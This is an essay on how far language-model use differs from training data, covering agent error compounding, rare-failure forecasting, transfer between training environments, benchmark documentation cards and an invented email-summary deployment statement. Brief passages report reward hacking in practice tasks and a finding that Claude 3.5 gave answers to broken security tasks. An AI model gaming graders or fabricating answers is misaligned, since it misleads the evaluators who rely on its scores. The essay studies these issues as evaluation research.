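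The three models are from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were acting out a scenario, and people with real symptoms might have reported them more carefully. Still, a developer who looked only at the 94.9% figure would have badly misjudged how much the models helped.

### When an agent's actions determine its inputs

An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for example by editing files, running a program and reading the result. Its first input comes from a user, but what it reads later depends on what it has done. An agent can therefore start from an ordinary request and reach a situation that its training data never covered.

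Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. In imitation learning, a model learns from recordings of an expert. Suppose the model makes a mistake with probability e at each step when it is in a situation the expert would have reached. If it always stayed in such situations, it would average eT mistakes over a task of T steps.

After a mistake, however, it may be somewhere the expert never went. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong. The chance that the first mistake happens at step t is at most e, and it spoils that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Adding this up over all steps gives

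expected wrong steps ≤ e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e × T(T + 1) / 2

For long tasks this grows like eT²/2. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, a model that stayed in familiar situations would get 0.1 steps wrong on average. With the worst kind of compounding, it gets about 5 wrong. If the task is twice as long, the first number doubles to 0.2, but the second nearly quadruples to about 19. (The bound gives 20, slightly too much, because it ignores the fact that the first mistake can happen only once.)

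An i.i.d. test would not detect how badly the model behaves after a mistake, because the developer would be testing it on single steps from held-back recordings of the expert, and it passes 99.9% of those.

The pattern breaks when the agent can recover. If it needs at most k steps to return to a familiar situation, each mistake costs at most k steps, and the total is

expected wrong steps ≤ e × k × T

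With k = 3, the average number of wrong steps is at most 0.3 for a 100-step task and 0.6 for a 200-step task, so it again grows linearly. A programming agent can often recover in this way because a failed test reveals the mistake and version control can undo it, but an agent that has emailed the wrong customer cannot take the message back.

Training can also make recovery more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a method in which the model acts, an expert says what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the model also trains on those corrections. Reinforcement learning similarly lets the model learn from the consequences of its own actions. An agent trained in these ways has seen at least some of its own mistakes, so the quadratic formula applies more to pure imitation than to current agents.

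Recovery also matters less if one mistake ruins the task. If the chance of a mistake at each step is e = 0.001, an agent gets through 100 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time and through 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. These figures hold even if every step looks like the training data.

### Rare failures among billions of requests

Suppose the near-i.i.d. claim is true in its strongest form, so that every request is a fresh draw from the test distribution. A developer tests 10,000 requests and sees no serious failure. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, because a model with that rate would pass such a test one time in twenty. By June 2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day. A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean almost 800,000 serious failures daily.

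Even if only one message in a million leads to a serious failure, there would still be about 2,600 such failures a day, and a test of 10,000 messages would have a 99% chance of missing the problem. Average performance carries over from testing to use, as i.i.d. theory predicts, but the test is too small to reliably catch failures this rare.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such cases in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so each request has some probability p of producing a given bad behaviour, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. For most requests p is practically zero. The researchers estimate p for each request in a modest test and look at the largest values. They find that the largest p among n requests tends to rise in a regular way,

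−ln(largest p) ≈ a × n^(−b)

where a and b are numbers fitted to the test. Suppose that the largest p is 0.1% among 1,000 requests and 1% among 10,000. On the left-hand side, that is a fall from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase, the largest p is about 5% among 100,000 requests and 13% among a million. A developer could thus expect to meet a request that quite often brings out the behaviour, without having seen one in testing.

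Jones and colleagues report that forecasts of this kind worked for several harmful behaviours when the number of requests was up to a thousand times the number tested. But the forecasts extrapolate from the tail of one distribution, so the later requests have to come from the same source as the tested ones. If a new group of users arrives or people discover a new way of phrasing a dangerous request, the fitted curve may no longer apply.

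## Whether wider training data can replace generalisation

A defender of the near-i.i.d. claim can argue that even if a corpus doesn't yet cover everything people ask for, developers can close each gap as they find it, so models never need to generalise far. If a model does badly on expense reports, for example, its developer can collect expense reports or build practice tasks until the training data covers them well. Whether this works depends on how fast new gaps appear and how much closing one helps with the rest.

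### The case for covering each task

In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025), Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that even if AI progress stalled completely, developers could automate office work within about five years, because data on these jobs are valuable and fairly easy to collect. He thought this would be true even if they had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". His colleague Sholto Douglas agreed that current algorithms are good enough, given enough of the right data, and said the cost would be trivial compared with the salaries now paid for the work. Douglas didn't expect progress to stall and offered this as a fallback.

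Their confidence came from reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result. Douglas told Patel that reinforcement learning can produce expert performance when the feedback is good, but that so far this had been shown conclusively only in mathematics and competitive programming. There is no comparable check for a good essay. Longer tasks may be easier to judge in one respect, since it is fairly clear whether a website works and people like it. But a model has to get many steps right before it receives that reward. Douglas suggested that pretraining on recordings of people's screens at work could make models capable of reaching it.

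Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers about how they build practice tasks for models. For example, a model might have to make a table of revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and an automatic grader would compare the table with a reference solution. The first tasks were in mathematics and coding, and demand is now growing for office work such as filing reports and updating customer records. The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task. Several wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2–3% of the time, so this method alone can't cover something a model cannot do at all.

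Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to build. Mechanize, in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimates the cost of computation as well, assuming 64 attempts per task and 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If developers use each task in five training runs, this comes to $2,400. Mechanize, which sells training environments, uses the figure to argue that developers should spend more on them.

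If covering a job takes 1,000 tasks at $4,000 each, including computation, the total is $4 million, while 10,000 workers earning $60,000 each would be paid $600 million a year. Douglas and Bricken's economic argument is strong for such jobs, provided that the tasks cover the work.

Training a model for a task can cost more than paying people to do it. In Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a biologist says that her work includes looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and that every job contains many such small tasks, which change from day to day. If three people in one laboratory each earn $60,000 a year and spend a twentieth of their time on the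 slides, that work costs $9,000 a year in salaries (3 × 0.05 × $60,000). Ten training tasks at $4,000 each would cost more than four times that annual amount.

A model trained on recordings of accountants at work learns their mistakes too, just as it learns the wrong answers in forum threads. The researcher Beren Millidge adds that better prediction doesn't bring out behaviour that is missing from the text. For example, the most probable continuation of "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is" is that nobody has found one. A perfect predictor would give that answer even if it could work out a cure.

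Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its recorded data, but only where someone can judge the results. Millidge is uncertain how much new knowledge a model could derive by combining what is in its corpus. Astra's two Erdős proofs were new, but developers no longer train such models by prediction alone.

### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, who created the original ARC puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Skill gained this way is not evidence that the system could learn a different task. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its experience and what it knew at the start. If one program reaches a chess rating after a hundred games and another needs ten million to reach the same rating,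 they play equally well, but the first is much better at learning.

This argument is about what a high score proves, but a company that only wants its expense reports filed has no reason to care how the model learned to file them. In a 2024 conversation with Patel, Chollet accepted that memorisation could in principle be enough in a completely static world and could potentially automate many jobs, but he objected that the world keeps changing. He and the two Anthropic researchers therefore disagree less about what training data can achieve than about how much of an office job stays the same.

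Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why they did so well on difficult tests but had much less economic effect than he would have expected. In one of his examples, a model fixes a bug but introduces another, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He suspects that developers, perhaps unintentionally, choose training tasks that resemble the benchmarks, and that the resulting skills don't carry over well to ordinary work.

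Sutskever compares this to two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

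The analogy fits what Spiesberger and colleagues found when they trained a model on near-copies of test items, but it is not a measurement. It also combines the question of how many examples a learner needs with the question of how widely it can apply what it learns. A learner might need many examples and still apply the lesson widely. Sutskever's comparison with a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours shows that people need few examples, but it is weaker evidence of how far their skill extends.

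Patel takes developers' investment in training environments as evidence that they expect models to keep generalising poorly. If models could soon learn on the job, he argues, teaching them in advance to use Excel or a web browser would be pointless, since people don't practise every program they might ever need. He agrees that for common tools such as browsers, teaching the skill once is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately. But he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

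The spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. Airlines retrain experienced pilots for each new type of aircraft because mistakes can have serious consequences, even though pilots generalise well. A developer might likewise pay to raise a model's success rate on spreadsheets from 90% to 99% even if the model had learned to use them without special training. Bricken also pointed out in the earlier interview that a person opening Photoshop for the first time would probably look for a demonstration.

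### Requests that keep changing

In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the researcher Shashwat Goel (shash42) says developers can now train for almost any kind of task they can describe, partly because models can turn existing data into new practice material. But the number of kinds of task people could describe grows combinatorially, as the number of sets of language skills did. Everyone wants something slightly different, and those wants keep changing. Once a model becomes good at one thing, people start using it for others, which exposes new gaps.

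A simple calculation shows what this does to coverage. Let u be the share of requests that the training data do not cover. Each month, new kinds of request replace a share d of the covered ones, and the developer manages to cover a share c of the uncovered ones. Then u stops changing when as many requests enter the uncovered group as leave it:

d × (1 − u) = c × u, so u = d / (d + c)

If d is 0.5% and c is 50%, the uncovered share settles at about 1%, or about 2% if requests change twice as fast. The developer can keep it small by working quickly but can never get it to zero while requests keep changing. Nobody seems to have measured d. Changes in what people ask ChatGPT for don't reveal it, because the training data may have covered the new requests as well as it covered the old ones.

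The calculation also treats every request as either covered or not, which Goel would reject. He describes generalisation as a spectrum and says what matters is how far a model can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen. By his account, models already handle many requests outside their training distribution, particularly in coding and when a request combines kinds of data they know. His post reports no experiments, but his claim agrees with the results on long chains of string operations. A new kind of request therefore doesn't always need new training data. How often new data is needed depends on how much a model's existing training helps with new kinds of request.

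### Whether training in one environment helps in others

Supporters of broad training argue that it does more than add one skill at a time. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who work at Mechanize, concede that reinforcement learning in a few narrow environments generalises poorly. They compare it to language modelling before GPT-3, when developers fine-tuned a separate model for each task. GPT-3's broad training let it pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and they expect reinforcement learning in thousands of varied environments to have a similar effect.

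Replacing generalisation with wider training data would take a lot of material. DeepSeek-R1 was trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Barnett and colleagues estimate that using as much computation for reinforcement learning as the largest models use for pretraining would require tasks that represent about 10,000 years of human work. If each task took a person eight hours, this would be about 11 million tasks. At $200 to $2,000 each, they would cost between $2 billion and $22 billion to build.

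Barnett and colleagues propose to save money by having models rebuild existing software from a detailed specification. The grader then only needs to check that the copy behaves like the original. They admit that the task is somewhat artificial and doubt that it would be enough to automate all work.

The idea that breadth produces generalisation is older than these proposals. Gwern argues in *Scaling hypothesis* that a network can rely on superficial patterns or memorisation when its data set is small, but that internet-scale text poses so many difficult problems that the network has to learn how to learn. In *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization*, Jang (2021) suggested that more language data might improve generalisation even in robots. He describes a robot that could put a bottle in a tray, although it had never trained on this task or seen the two objects together. The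 robot received its instructions through a pretrained language model, which linked the new command to ones the robot already knew.

If these writers are right, wide training data produces generalisation rather than replacing it. Researchers can test this by training a model in some environments and evaluating it in others.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning in five simulated environments, one at a time. The table shows the change in its average score, in points out of 100.

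| Trained in | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with search results) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained about 41 points in the environments it had trained in and 3 points in others. The 3-point average combines large gains and large losses. Training on search questions raised the shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1 but lowered the household score from 26.6 to 16.8. Training in BabyAI cut the shopping score to 10.3.

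Skills carried over much better between tasks within one environment. Training on only the easier shopping tasks raised the model's score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. A developer apparently needs to include the online shop in training, but not every task in it. Xi and colleagues also report that training in several environments, together or one after another, gave good results with little forgetting. That supports Douglas and Bricken's plan, at least for environments the developer knows about in advance.

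Adding an environment can also make a model worse in others. In preliminary experiments for *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that scores in unseen environments fell as scores in the training environment rose. They used Llama 3.1 8B and four environments, two of which also appear in Xi's study. They first trained the model on worked examples to give it some initial ability in a simulated science laboratory. Such training preserved the model's skills in the environments the examples covered, even when later reinforcement learning used other environments, but performance dropped in environments the examples did not cover.

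A training environment's resemblance to the test environment was a poor guide to how much it would help. ALFWorld, where the model opens fridges and picks up apples, looks much more like the science laboratory than Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. Yet training on Sokoban led to better results in the laboratory. Liu and colleagues found that training transferred better from environments where the model sees more information at each step and needs more complex planning. Four environments are too few to establish this by correlation. However, the model's performance in other environments also improved when the researchers added small amounts of irrelevant detail to what it saw during training, which is better evidence that the amount of information matters.

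How well training transfers also depends on the subject. According to *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, practice in mathematics, code and science transfers well to other domains, while practice in subjects such as abstract logic hardly does. The survey attributes this to how much of each subject the pretraining corpora contain. If so, reinforcement learning helps least where the corpus has the largest gaps, as the experiment with zoo and school problems also suggested. Even practice in mathematics may not carry over to office work. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other capabilities.

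These transfer experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and a handful of environments, so they don't test whether training in thousands of environments would produce broad ability. They do show that developers can't assume it would. The leading models of 2026 have trained in many more environments, but without a list of them, outsiders can't tell which of the models' successes are due to transfer.

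### Learning from the prompt

A user can also fill a gap without further training by putting the missing material in the prompt. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 could translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, using a grammar book and other reference material in its prompt. When Patel raised this example, Chollet replied that a model able to learn so efficiently should also do well on the ARC puzzles, which are simpler. Models have since become far better at such tests, including the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, though they may have trained on similar ones.

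Bricken advised people disappointed by a model to check that they had given it enough context, or the tools to find it. Providing context can help a great deal, as when worked examples removed most of GPT-4's difficulty with base 9 arithmetic. For the laboratory with the unusual slides, a page of instructions and a few labelled pictures would take far less work to prepare than a set of training tasks.

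Patel objected that a model may come to understand his work well during a session but loses that understanding when the session ends. People improve through practice, not because somebody rewrites their instructions. Douglas replied that models can keep written notes, but left open whether notes will be enough or whether developers will have to update a model's parameters for each user. Some skills are hard to put into words. An experienced biologist may recognise a macrophage at once but be unable to say how.

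Supplying material in the prompt is therefore an alternative to collecting training data, but it doesn't show that models can do without complex generalisation. A model that reads a laboratory's instructions and applies them to a slide it has never seen is generalising in the way Chollet wants to measure, even if it learned to use instructions from a very large corpus.

### When the uncovered part matters

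Even when training data covers almost every request, the few it misses can account for a large share of a model's errors. Suppose that training covers 99% of requests, and that the model gets 1% of those and 40% of the rest wrong. Among 100,000 requests, it will make 990 errors on the covered ones and 400 on the uncovered ones. The uncovered 1% of requests therefore accounts for about 29% of the errors (400 / 1,390).

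Unfamiliar requests may also be the ones where a mistake is most expensive. An ordinary email with an awkward sentence costs its sender little, while a wrong answer about an unusual drug interaction could be very serious. If an error on an uncovered request costs 50 times as much as one on a covered request, the uncovered part accounts for

(400 × 50) / (400 × 50 + 990) = 20,000 / 20,990

or about 95% of the total cost. The ratio doesn't need to be nearly so high for the uncovered part to matter more than the rest. It causes over half of the cost once its errors are about 2.5 times as expensive (990 / 400).

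These assumptions change what the developer should work on. The table counts the cost in units of one error on a covered request.

| | Errors per 100,000 requests | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,390 | 20,990 |
| Halve the error rate on covered requests | 895 | 20,495 |
| Cover half of the uncovered requests | 1,195 | 10,995 |
| Halve the error rate on uncovered requests | 1,190 | 10,990 |

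Halving the error rate on familiar requests removes the most errors but lowers their total cost by only about 2%. Extending the training data to half of the uncovered requests cuts the cost almost in half, and so does improving generalisation enough to halve the number of mistakes on uncovered requests. The choice between more data and better generalisation therefore depends on which is cheaper and lasts longer. New data are the obvious choice if the missing requests are all of one stable kind, such as a new tax form, but better generalisation is probably the only practical option if they are a thousand different things that each come up once.

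The 40% error rate in this example would be hard to measure. A random test of 1,000 requests would include only about ten uncovered ones. If the model got four of those wrong, its true error rate on such requests could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. To get a useful estimate, the developer would have to seek out unusual requests and test many more of them than a random sample contains.

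## Stating and justifying the assumption

A company that doesn't search for unusual requests assumes that its users mostly send ordinary ones. Hupkes and colleagues don't object to such assumptions, but they say that researchers who believe their setup requires no generalisation should "clearly state so and explain why that is the case". They don't describe what a good explanation would contain.

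### What the review found

The request comes at the end of a review of 449 papers, which report 619 experiments. All the papers come from the ACL Anthology, an online archive of NLP research, and have a form of "generalisation" or "generalise" in the title or abstract. The journal version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), covers over 700 experiments.

Many of these studies assumed a shift between training and test data without checking for one. Hupkes and colleagues describe three such situations. Some researchers rely on general knowledge of language to argue that a shift is plausible. Others can't check because the training data are secret. The rest, including the teams that built GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, have the data but publish no extensive analysis of them.

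The share of assumed shifts rose over the five years the review covers, which Hupkes and colleagues call a move in the wrong direction. They suspect the main cause is the growth of general-purpose training corpora, many of which are not public. Most assumed shifts occurred when researchers tested a pretrained model without training it further. People now routinely test commercial models this way, so assumed shifts have probably become more common since the review.

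The review can't show how many researchers make the opposite assumption. A researcher who thinks generalisation is unnecessary has little reason to mention it in an abstract, so a search for the word would miss the paper. The request is meant to reveal these unstated assumptions.

For studies that do test generalisation, Hupkes and colleagues offer an evaluation card, a small grid that researchers can print in their papers. They mark why they ran each experiment, what type of generalisation it tests, what kind of shift it involves, where the shift comes from, and which stages of training and testing it falls between. For BERT's test on HANS, for example, they would mark robustness, covariate shift, generated test data, and a shift between the fine-tuning data and the test data.

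The card makes some mismatches between a study's motivation and its data easy to notice. More than 20% of the studies with a practical motivation used artificially split or fully generated data, and Hupkes and colleagues question how much researchers can learn from such data about practical use. But their example card has boxes for covariate, label, full and assumed shift, and none for "no shift", so a researcher who believes the near-i.i.d. claim would have nothing to mark. The card also has no space for evidence, and it would need both to serve the request.

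### Claims that a model goes beyond its training data

People who make the opposite claim need to justify it too. In *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, Rogers and Luccioni (2024) found that researchers use "emergent" in at least four ways when describing the properties of language models. One use refers to an ability that a model has without explicit training for it. That could mean that the training data contained nothing relevant, or only that the developers didn't know what the data contained. In the second case, Rogers and Luccioni remark, training a language model is a very expensive way to find out what is on the web. ChatGPT, for example, can produce plausible but often illegal chess moves, which is unsurprising given how many chess transcripts are on the web.

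Establishing the stronger meaning would require showing that nothing in the training data could have been the basis for the model's output. Outsiders can't do this when the data are secret. Rogers and Luccioni knew of no adequate method even for open data, and concluded that there was no evidence for emergent properties in this sense.

Passing a newly written test doesn't prove that a model can generalise, because a new question may closely resemble an old one. In a study of three popular question-answering benchmarks, about 30% of the test items had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' own training data, which are tiny compared with a web corpus. Researchers may even have supplied test material themselves. Until spring 2023, OpenAI's default policy did not exclude prompts sent through its API from training, and thousands of researchers had used the API to try out their hardest test cases.

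Researchers came close to meeting this strict standard when they filtered grammatical constructions out of the corpus and found that models still learned them. Methods of searching open corpora by meaning have also improved since 2024. Outsiders studying a commercial model cannot use either approach.

Rogers and Luccioni make a claim that needs the same kind of support. They write that many, if not most, applications diverge from the training data, because users bring up new topics, language changes and the correct answers to factual questions change. All of this happens, but they don't measure how many requests it affects. The claim that most uses are far from the training data is about a corpus and a stream of requests, as is the claim that most uses are close, and neither should be accepted by default.

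### What developers disclose

Developers of commercial models hold most of the evidence. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues found adequate information on train-test overlap for only nine of 30 developers. They argue that any developer who publishes a score on a public test should also publish the overlap or release the training data, just as statisticians are expected to give confidence intervals with their results.

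Each developer received a score of 1 or 0. A developer scored 1 if its training data were public. Otherwise, it had to report the overlap between its training data and the public tests it had used, precisely enough to be meaningful, and describe its method clearly. A developer that had removed test items before training could count the overlap as zero. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0 for lack of detail about the method, and the other 20 models that scored 0 had no published analysis.

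Zhang, Klyman and colleagues contacted every developer that had scored 0 and offered it a chance to reply or publish more. Three of the nine passes resulted from this contact, so only six developers had disclosed enough without being asked. The researchers also tried to get developers to measure overlap using the same benchmarks and scripts. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others did, which the researchers attributed to a lack of incentives.

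One of their examples shows why the information matters. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its models had become much better at solving "capture the flag" tasks, computer security puzzles where the player must find a hidden string of text. The research organisation Transluce then found that Claude 3.5 was giving answers to broken tasks. Nobody can solve a broken task by working through it, so the model must have memorised those answers or made them up.

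The survey covers only results released before September 2024. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent audit of how completely people report test results in general, covering about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outside organisation had both reported a result, the outside organisation had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developer none. The settings describe how someone ran the test, not the training data, but a developer that leaves out even these is unlikely to have published a careful comparison of the test with its corpus.

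The European Union's AI Act requires less than Zhang, Klyman and colleagues ask for. Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. Such a summary can show that a corpus includes customer service forums, for instance, but not how much of the corpus resembles the requests a particular company receives.

Overlap with a public test doesn't show that either. Still, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues avoid the word "contamination" partly because overlap is not necessarily bad, and they ultimately want to know how much a model generalises. The same reasoning applies to real requests. A large overlap between the training data and real requests would support the near-i.i.d. claim, so developers who believe the claim have a reason to measure that overlap.

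### Recording what a benchmark assumes

A benchmark also rests on assumptions about how people will use a model. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) proposes recording these assumptions on BenchmarkCards. A benchmark's designers answer a list of factual questions about it once, and anyone who plans to use a model then compares each answer with their own situation. The researchers filled in a card for the randomised study in which people described symptoms to a chatbot.

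| Question | Benchmark | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Experienced doctors | Patients |
| Do they contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Partly, as patients may omit or misreport symptoms |
| One message or a conversation? | One message | A conversation |
| Does the model make the final decision? | Yes | No, the patient does |
| What counts as success? | The model picks the right diagnosis or treatment | Depends on whether the patient takes up the advice |

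The first three questions concern what Raman and colleagues call task assumptions, which researchers can test with records of conversations. The last two concern outcome assumptions, which they can test only with data on what people do after the conversation.

The models alone had named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using them did so in only 34%. Raman and colleagues estimated how much each assumption contributed to this gap of 61 percentage points. When they replaced the doctors' descriptions with single messages from patients, accuracy fell to 83%. With conversations instead of single messages, it fell to 64%. They attribute the rest of the gap to outcome assumptions:

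95% − 12 − 19 − 30 = 34%

The split between the 12 and the 19 points depends on which assumption Raman and colleagues relax first. The 30 points are what is left over, so they include anything the analysis missed. The researchers don't expect the numbers to hold for other cases. But if the numbers are roughly right here, about half of the gap would remain even if the benchmark's conversations were exactly like real ones. The near-i.i.d. claim is about what goes into the model, so it doesn't apply to that half.

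The other 31 points do not necessarily come from distance from the training data either, because the card compares real use with a benchmark rather than with a corpus.

Several other proposals have confusingly similar names. *EvalCards* (2025) sets out a standard way to report one model's results. It also mentions BenchmarkCards (2024), a separate design that explains what a benchmark measures. The Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues are also unrelated to the evaluation cards of Hupkes and colleagues.

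Raman and colleagues describe older documentation formats, such as the model cards that developers publish with their models, as widely adopted, but Reuel and colleagues write that forms completed by hand are not widely used. Both may be right, because a published document can leave most questions unanswered. In the audit, the median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the items that Reuel and colleagues looked for. Raman and colleagues suggest that conferences could require a completed BenchmarkCard with each new benchmark, which would at least not depend on goodwill.

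Reuel and colleagues instead fill in most of their cards automatically from existing publications. This saves work, but it can only collect information that is already written down, so a card can't include a comparison of a model's training data with its use if nobody has made one.

### A statement for an email tool

A useful justification can fit on one page. Suppose that a British boiler manufacturer wants a language model to summarise customers' emails for its support staff. (The company and its figures are invented.) Its statement might begin:

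> The tool summarises English emails to the support address, without attachments. The company drew 2,000 emails at random from the 240,000 that arrived between January and June 2026, after the model's training cut-off. Two staff members checked each summary. They counted an error as serious if the summary changed or left out a request, a date, a sum of money or a danger. They also tested 400 emails from each of two rare groups.

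| Emails | Share of all emails | Number tested | Serious errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100% | 2,000 | 30 (1.5%) | 1.1–2.1% |
| Gas leaks or carbon monoxide | 0.5% | 400 | 24 (6%) | 4.1–8.8% |
| Threads of more than ten messages | 2% | 400 | 36 (9%) | 6.6–12.2% |

> About 7% of emails are of a type missing from the random sample. Staff will read all emails about gas or carbon monoxide in full. The company assumes that future emails will be like those from January to June. It will withdraw this statement and test again if it changes the model, launches a product or enters another country, or if a monthly check of 200 summaries finds seven or more serious errors. The company does not know how closely the emails resemble the model's training data.

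The opening sentences name the deployment distribution so that readers know what the 1.5% error rate applies to. That rate doesn't cover letters, phone transcripts or emails in Polish. A random sample matters because staff who choose examples themselves tend to pick clear ones. Recent emails are also safer than old ones, because a developer can't have trained the model on emails written after training ended.

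The rare groups need their own test because a random sample of 2,000 would contain only about ten emails about gas or carbon monoxide. At an error rate of 6%, about 72 of the 1,200 dangerous cases in those six months would have had a seriously wrong summary. Hupkes and colleagues mention the related practice of judging a model by its accuracy on the group where it does worst. The company should find the rare cases by the codes that staff assigned when they closed each case, because a keyword search for "gas" would miss customers who wrote "rotten eggs".

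The 7% is a Good–Turing estimate. The company defined a type as a combination of product, problem and request, and 140 of the 2,000 emails were the only one of their type. The average error rate already allows for unusual emails, since a random sample contains them in their natural proportion. But any fixed list of test cases drawn from the sample would be incomplete, because by this estimate about 2,800 of the 40,000 emails that arrive each month would be of a type not in the sample. The 140 emails also give some idea of how well the tool summarises emails of rare types. If five of their summaries had serious errors, the rate would be 3.6%, more than twice the average, although with so few emails the true rate could be between about 1.5% and 8%.

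The limit of seven errors follows from the test result. If the error rate stays at 1.5%, a check of 200 summaries finds three serious errors on average, and seven or more in only about 3% of months. If the rate triples, the check finds seven or more in about 80% of months. The limit therefore detects a large deterioration quickly, with few false alarms. The check can't detect a problem with dangerous cases, because 200 emails include only about one of them, so the company would have to check those separately.

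By contrast, a supplier might say only that the model was trained on most of the internet, including millions of emails, so its training data covers everything a customer could write. That claim doesn't name a use or give an error rate, and no result could count against it. Even if true, it may be irrelevant, because the model has to produce summaries for a support team, and few of the emails in the corpus may come with one.

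The company's own statement depends on the assumption that future emails will resemble the ones the company tested, whatever was in the training data. This is a much weaker assumption than the near-i.i.d. claim, and a company can check it itself. It is enough for most practical decisions.

A researcher who also wanted to claim that the tool works because the emails resemble its training data would need a model with public training data, such as Olmo. The researcher could search that data for close equivalents of each email and compare the tool's error rates on emails with and without them. If the rates were about the same for emails of similar difficulty, resemblance to the training data would not explain the tool's success. If the rates clearly differed, the researcher would still need a further experiment, because emails with close equivalents may be easier.

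### Whether the request is reasonable

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so nobody outside them can say how close a request is to that data. This is a reason not to make claims about closeness as if they were known. A researcher who can't check can still write "assumed", as the evaluation card allows, and readers then know how much weight to give the conclusion.

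Developers can also provide evidence without revealing their data. Five of the nine that passed the survey by Zhang, Klyman and colleagues had published an analysis or a filtering method instead of the data. Similarly, a developer could search its corpus for equivalents of a sample of a customer's emails and report only the share of emails that had one. The customer would have to trust the developer, and the search would have to compare meaning, because string matching misses most equivalents. But the customer will send its emails to the model anyway, so the search need not expose much more of its data.

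Saying that most uses are "close to i.i.d." makes a claim about the distance between two bodies of text. Some may object to a request to justify this claim because nobody can measure that distance, and Hupkes and colleagues write that it is usually impossible in practice to estimate the actual difference between two natural distributions. But if the distance can't be measured at all, the claim is as problematic as the request to justify it.

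Fortunately, a user rarely needs a complete measurement. The boiler company could mix equal numbers of old and new emails and train a simple program to tell them apart. If the program does no better than guessing on emails it has not seen, it has found no difference between the two sets. If it does better, its answers also give an estimate of the density ratio. Write q(x) for the probability that the program gives to email x being new. Then

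r(x) ≈ q(x) / (1 − q(x))

so if the program is 90% sure that an email is new, emails like it are about nine times as common as before. The estimate is only as good as the program, which might have noticed nothing more than a new footer. The company therefore needs to read some of the emails with high ratios and check whether the tool makes more errors on them.

Raman and colleagues propose testing whether prompts and responses have the same distribution in the benchmark and in use. The result depends heavily on the amount of data. With 50 emails the test may miss a serious change, and with a million it will detect one too small to matter. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test is not sufficient, and that someone who knows the field has to judge whether it compared the right things. It is more useful to know how large a difference is and how it affects errors than whether the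 two distributions are exactly equal.

The most serious objection is that if the company has tested the model directly and knows that 1.5% of its summaries have serious errors, it does not need to know whether the model generalised or remembered. This is right for a single stable use with plenty of real requests. A direct test is better evidence than any comparison with a training corpus, so the company's statement relies on such a test.

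But even the best test uses past requests. To apply the result to next month's emails, the company has to assume that they will be similar, and it should state that assumption. The developer of a general assistant has a harder problem, because the assistant serves millions of people with different needs, and one average describes few of them well. Researchers who publish claims about what models can do in general have no single stream of requests to sample.

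A direct test is also impossible when a company is deciding whether to launch the tool, because nobody has used it yet. In a summary of their work, *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), Raman and colleagues recommend evaluating a medical tool in stages. Its developers first compare the benchmark's card with the planned use, then collect some real conversations and measure how much performance drops. They fix the largest problems before studying what patients do with the advice. At the start, the developers have only their assumptions to go on, and they can use the written list to decide what to test first.
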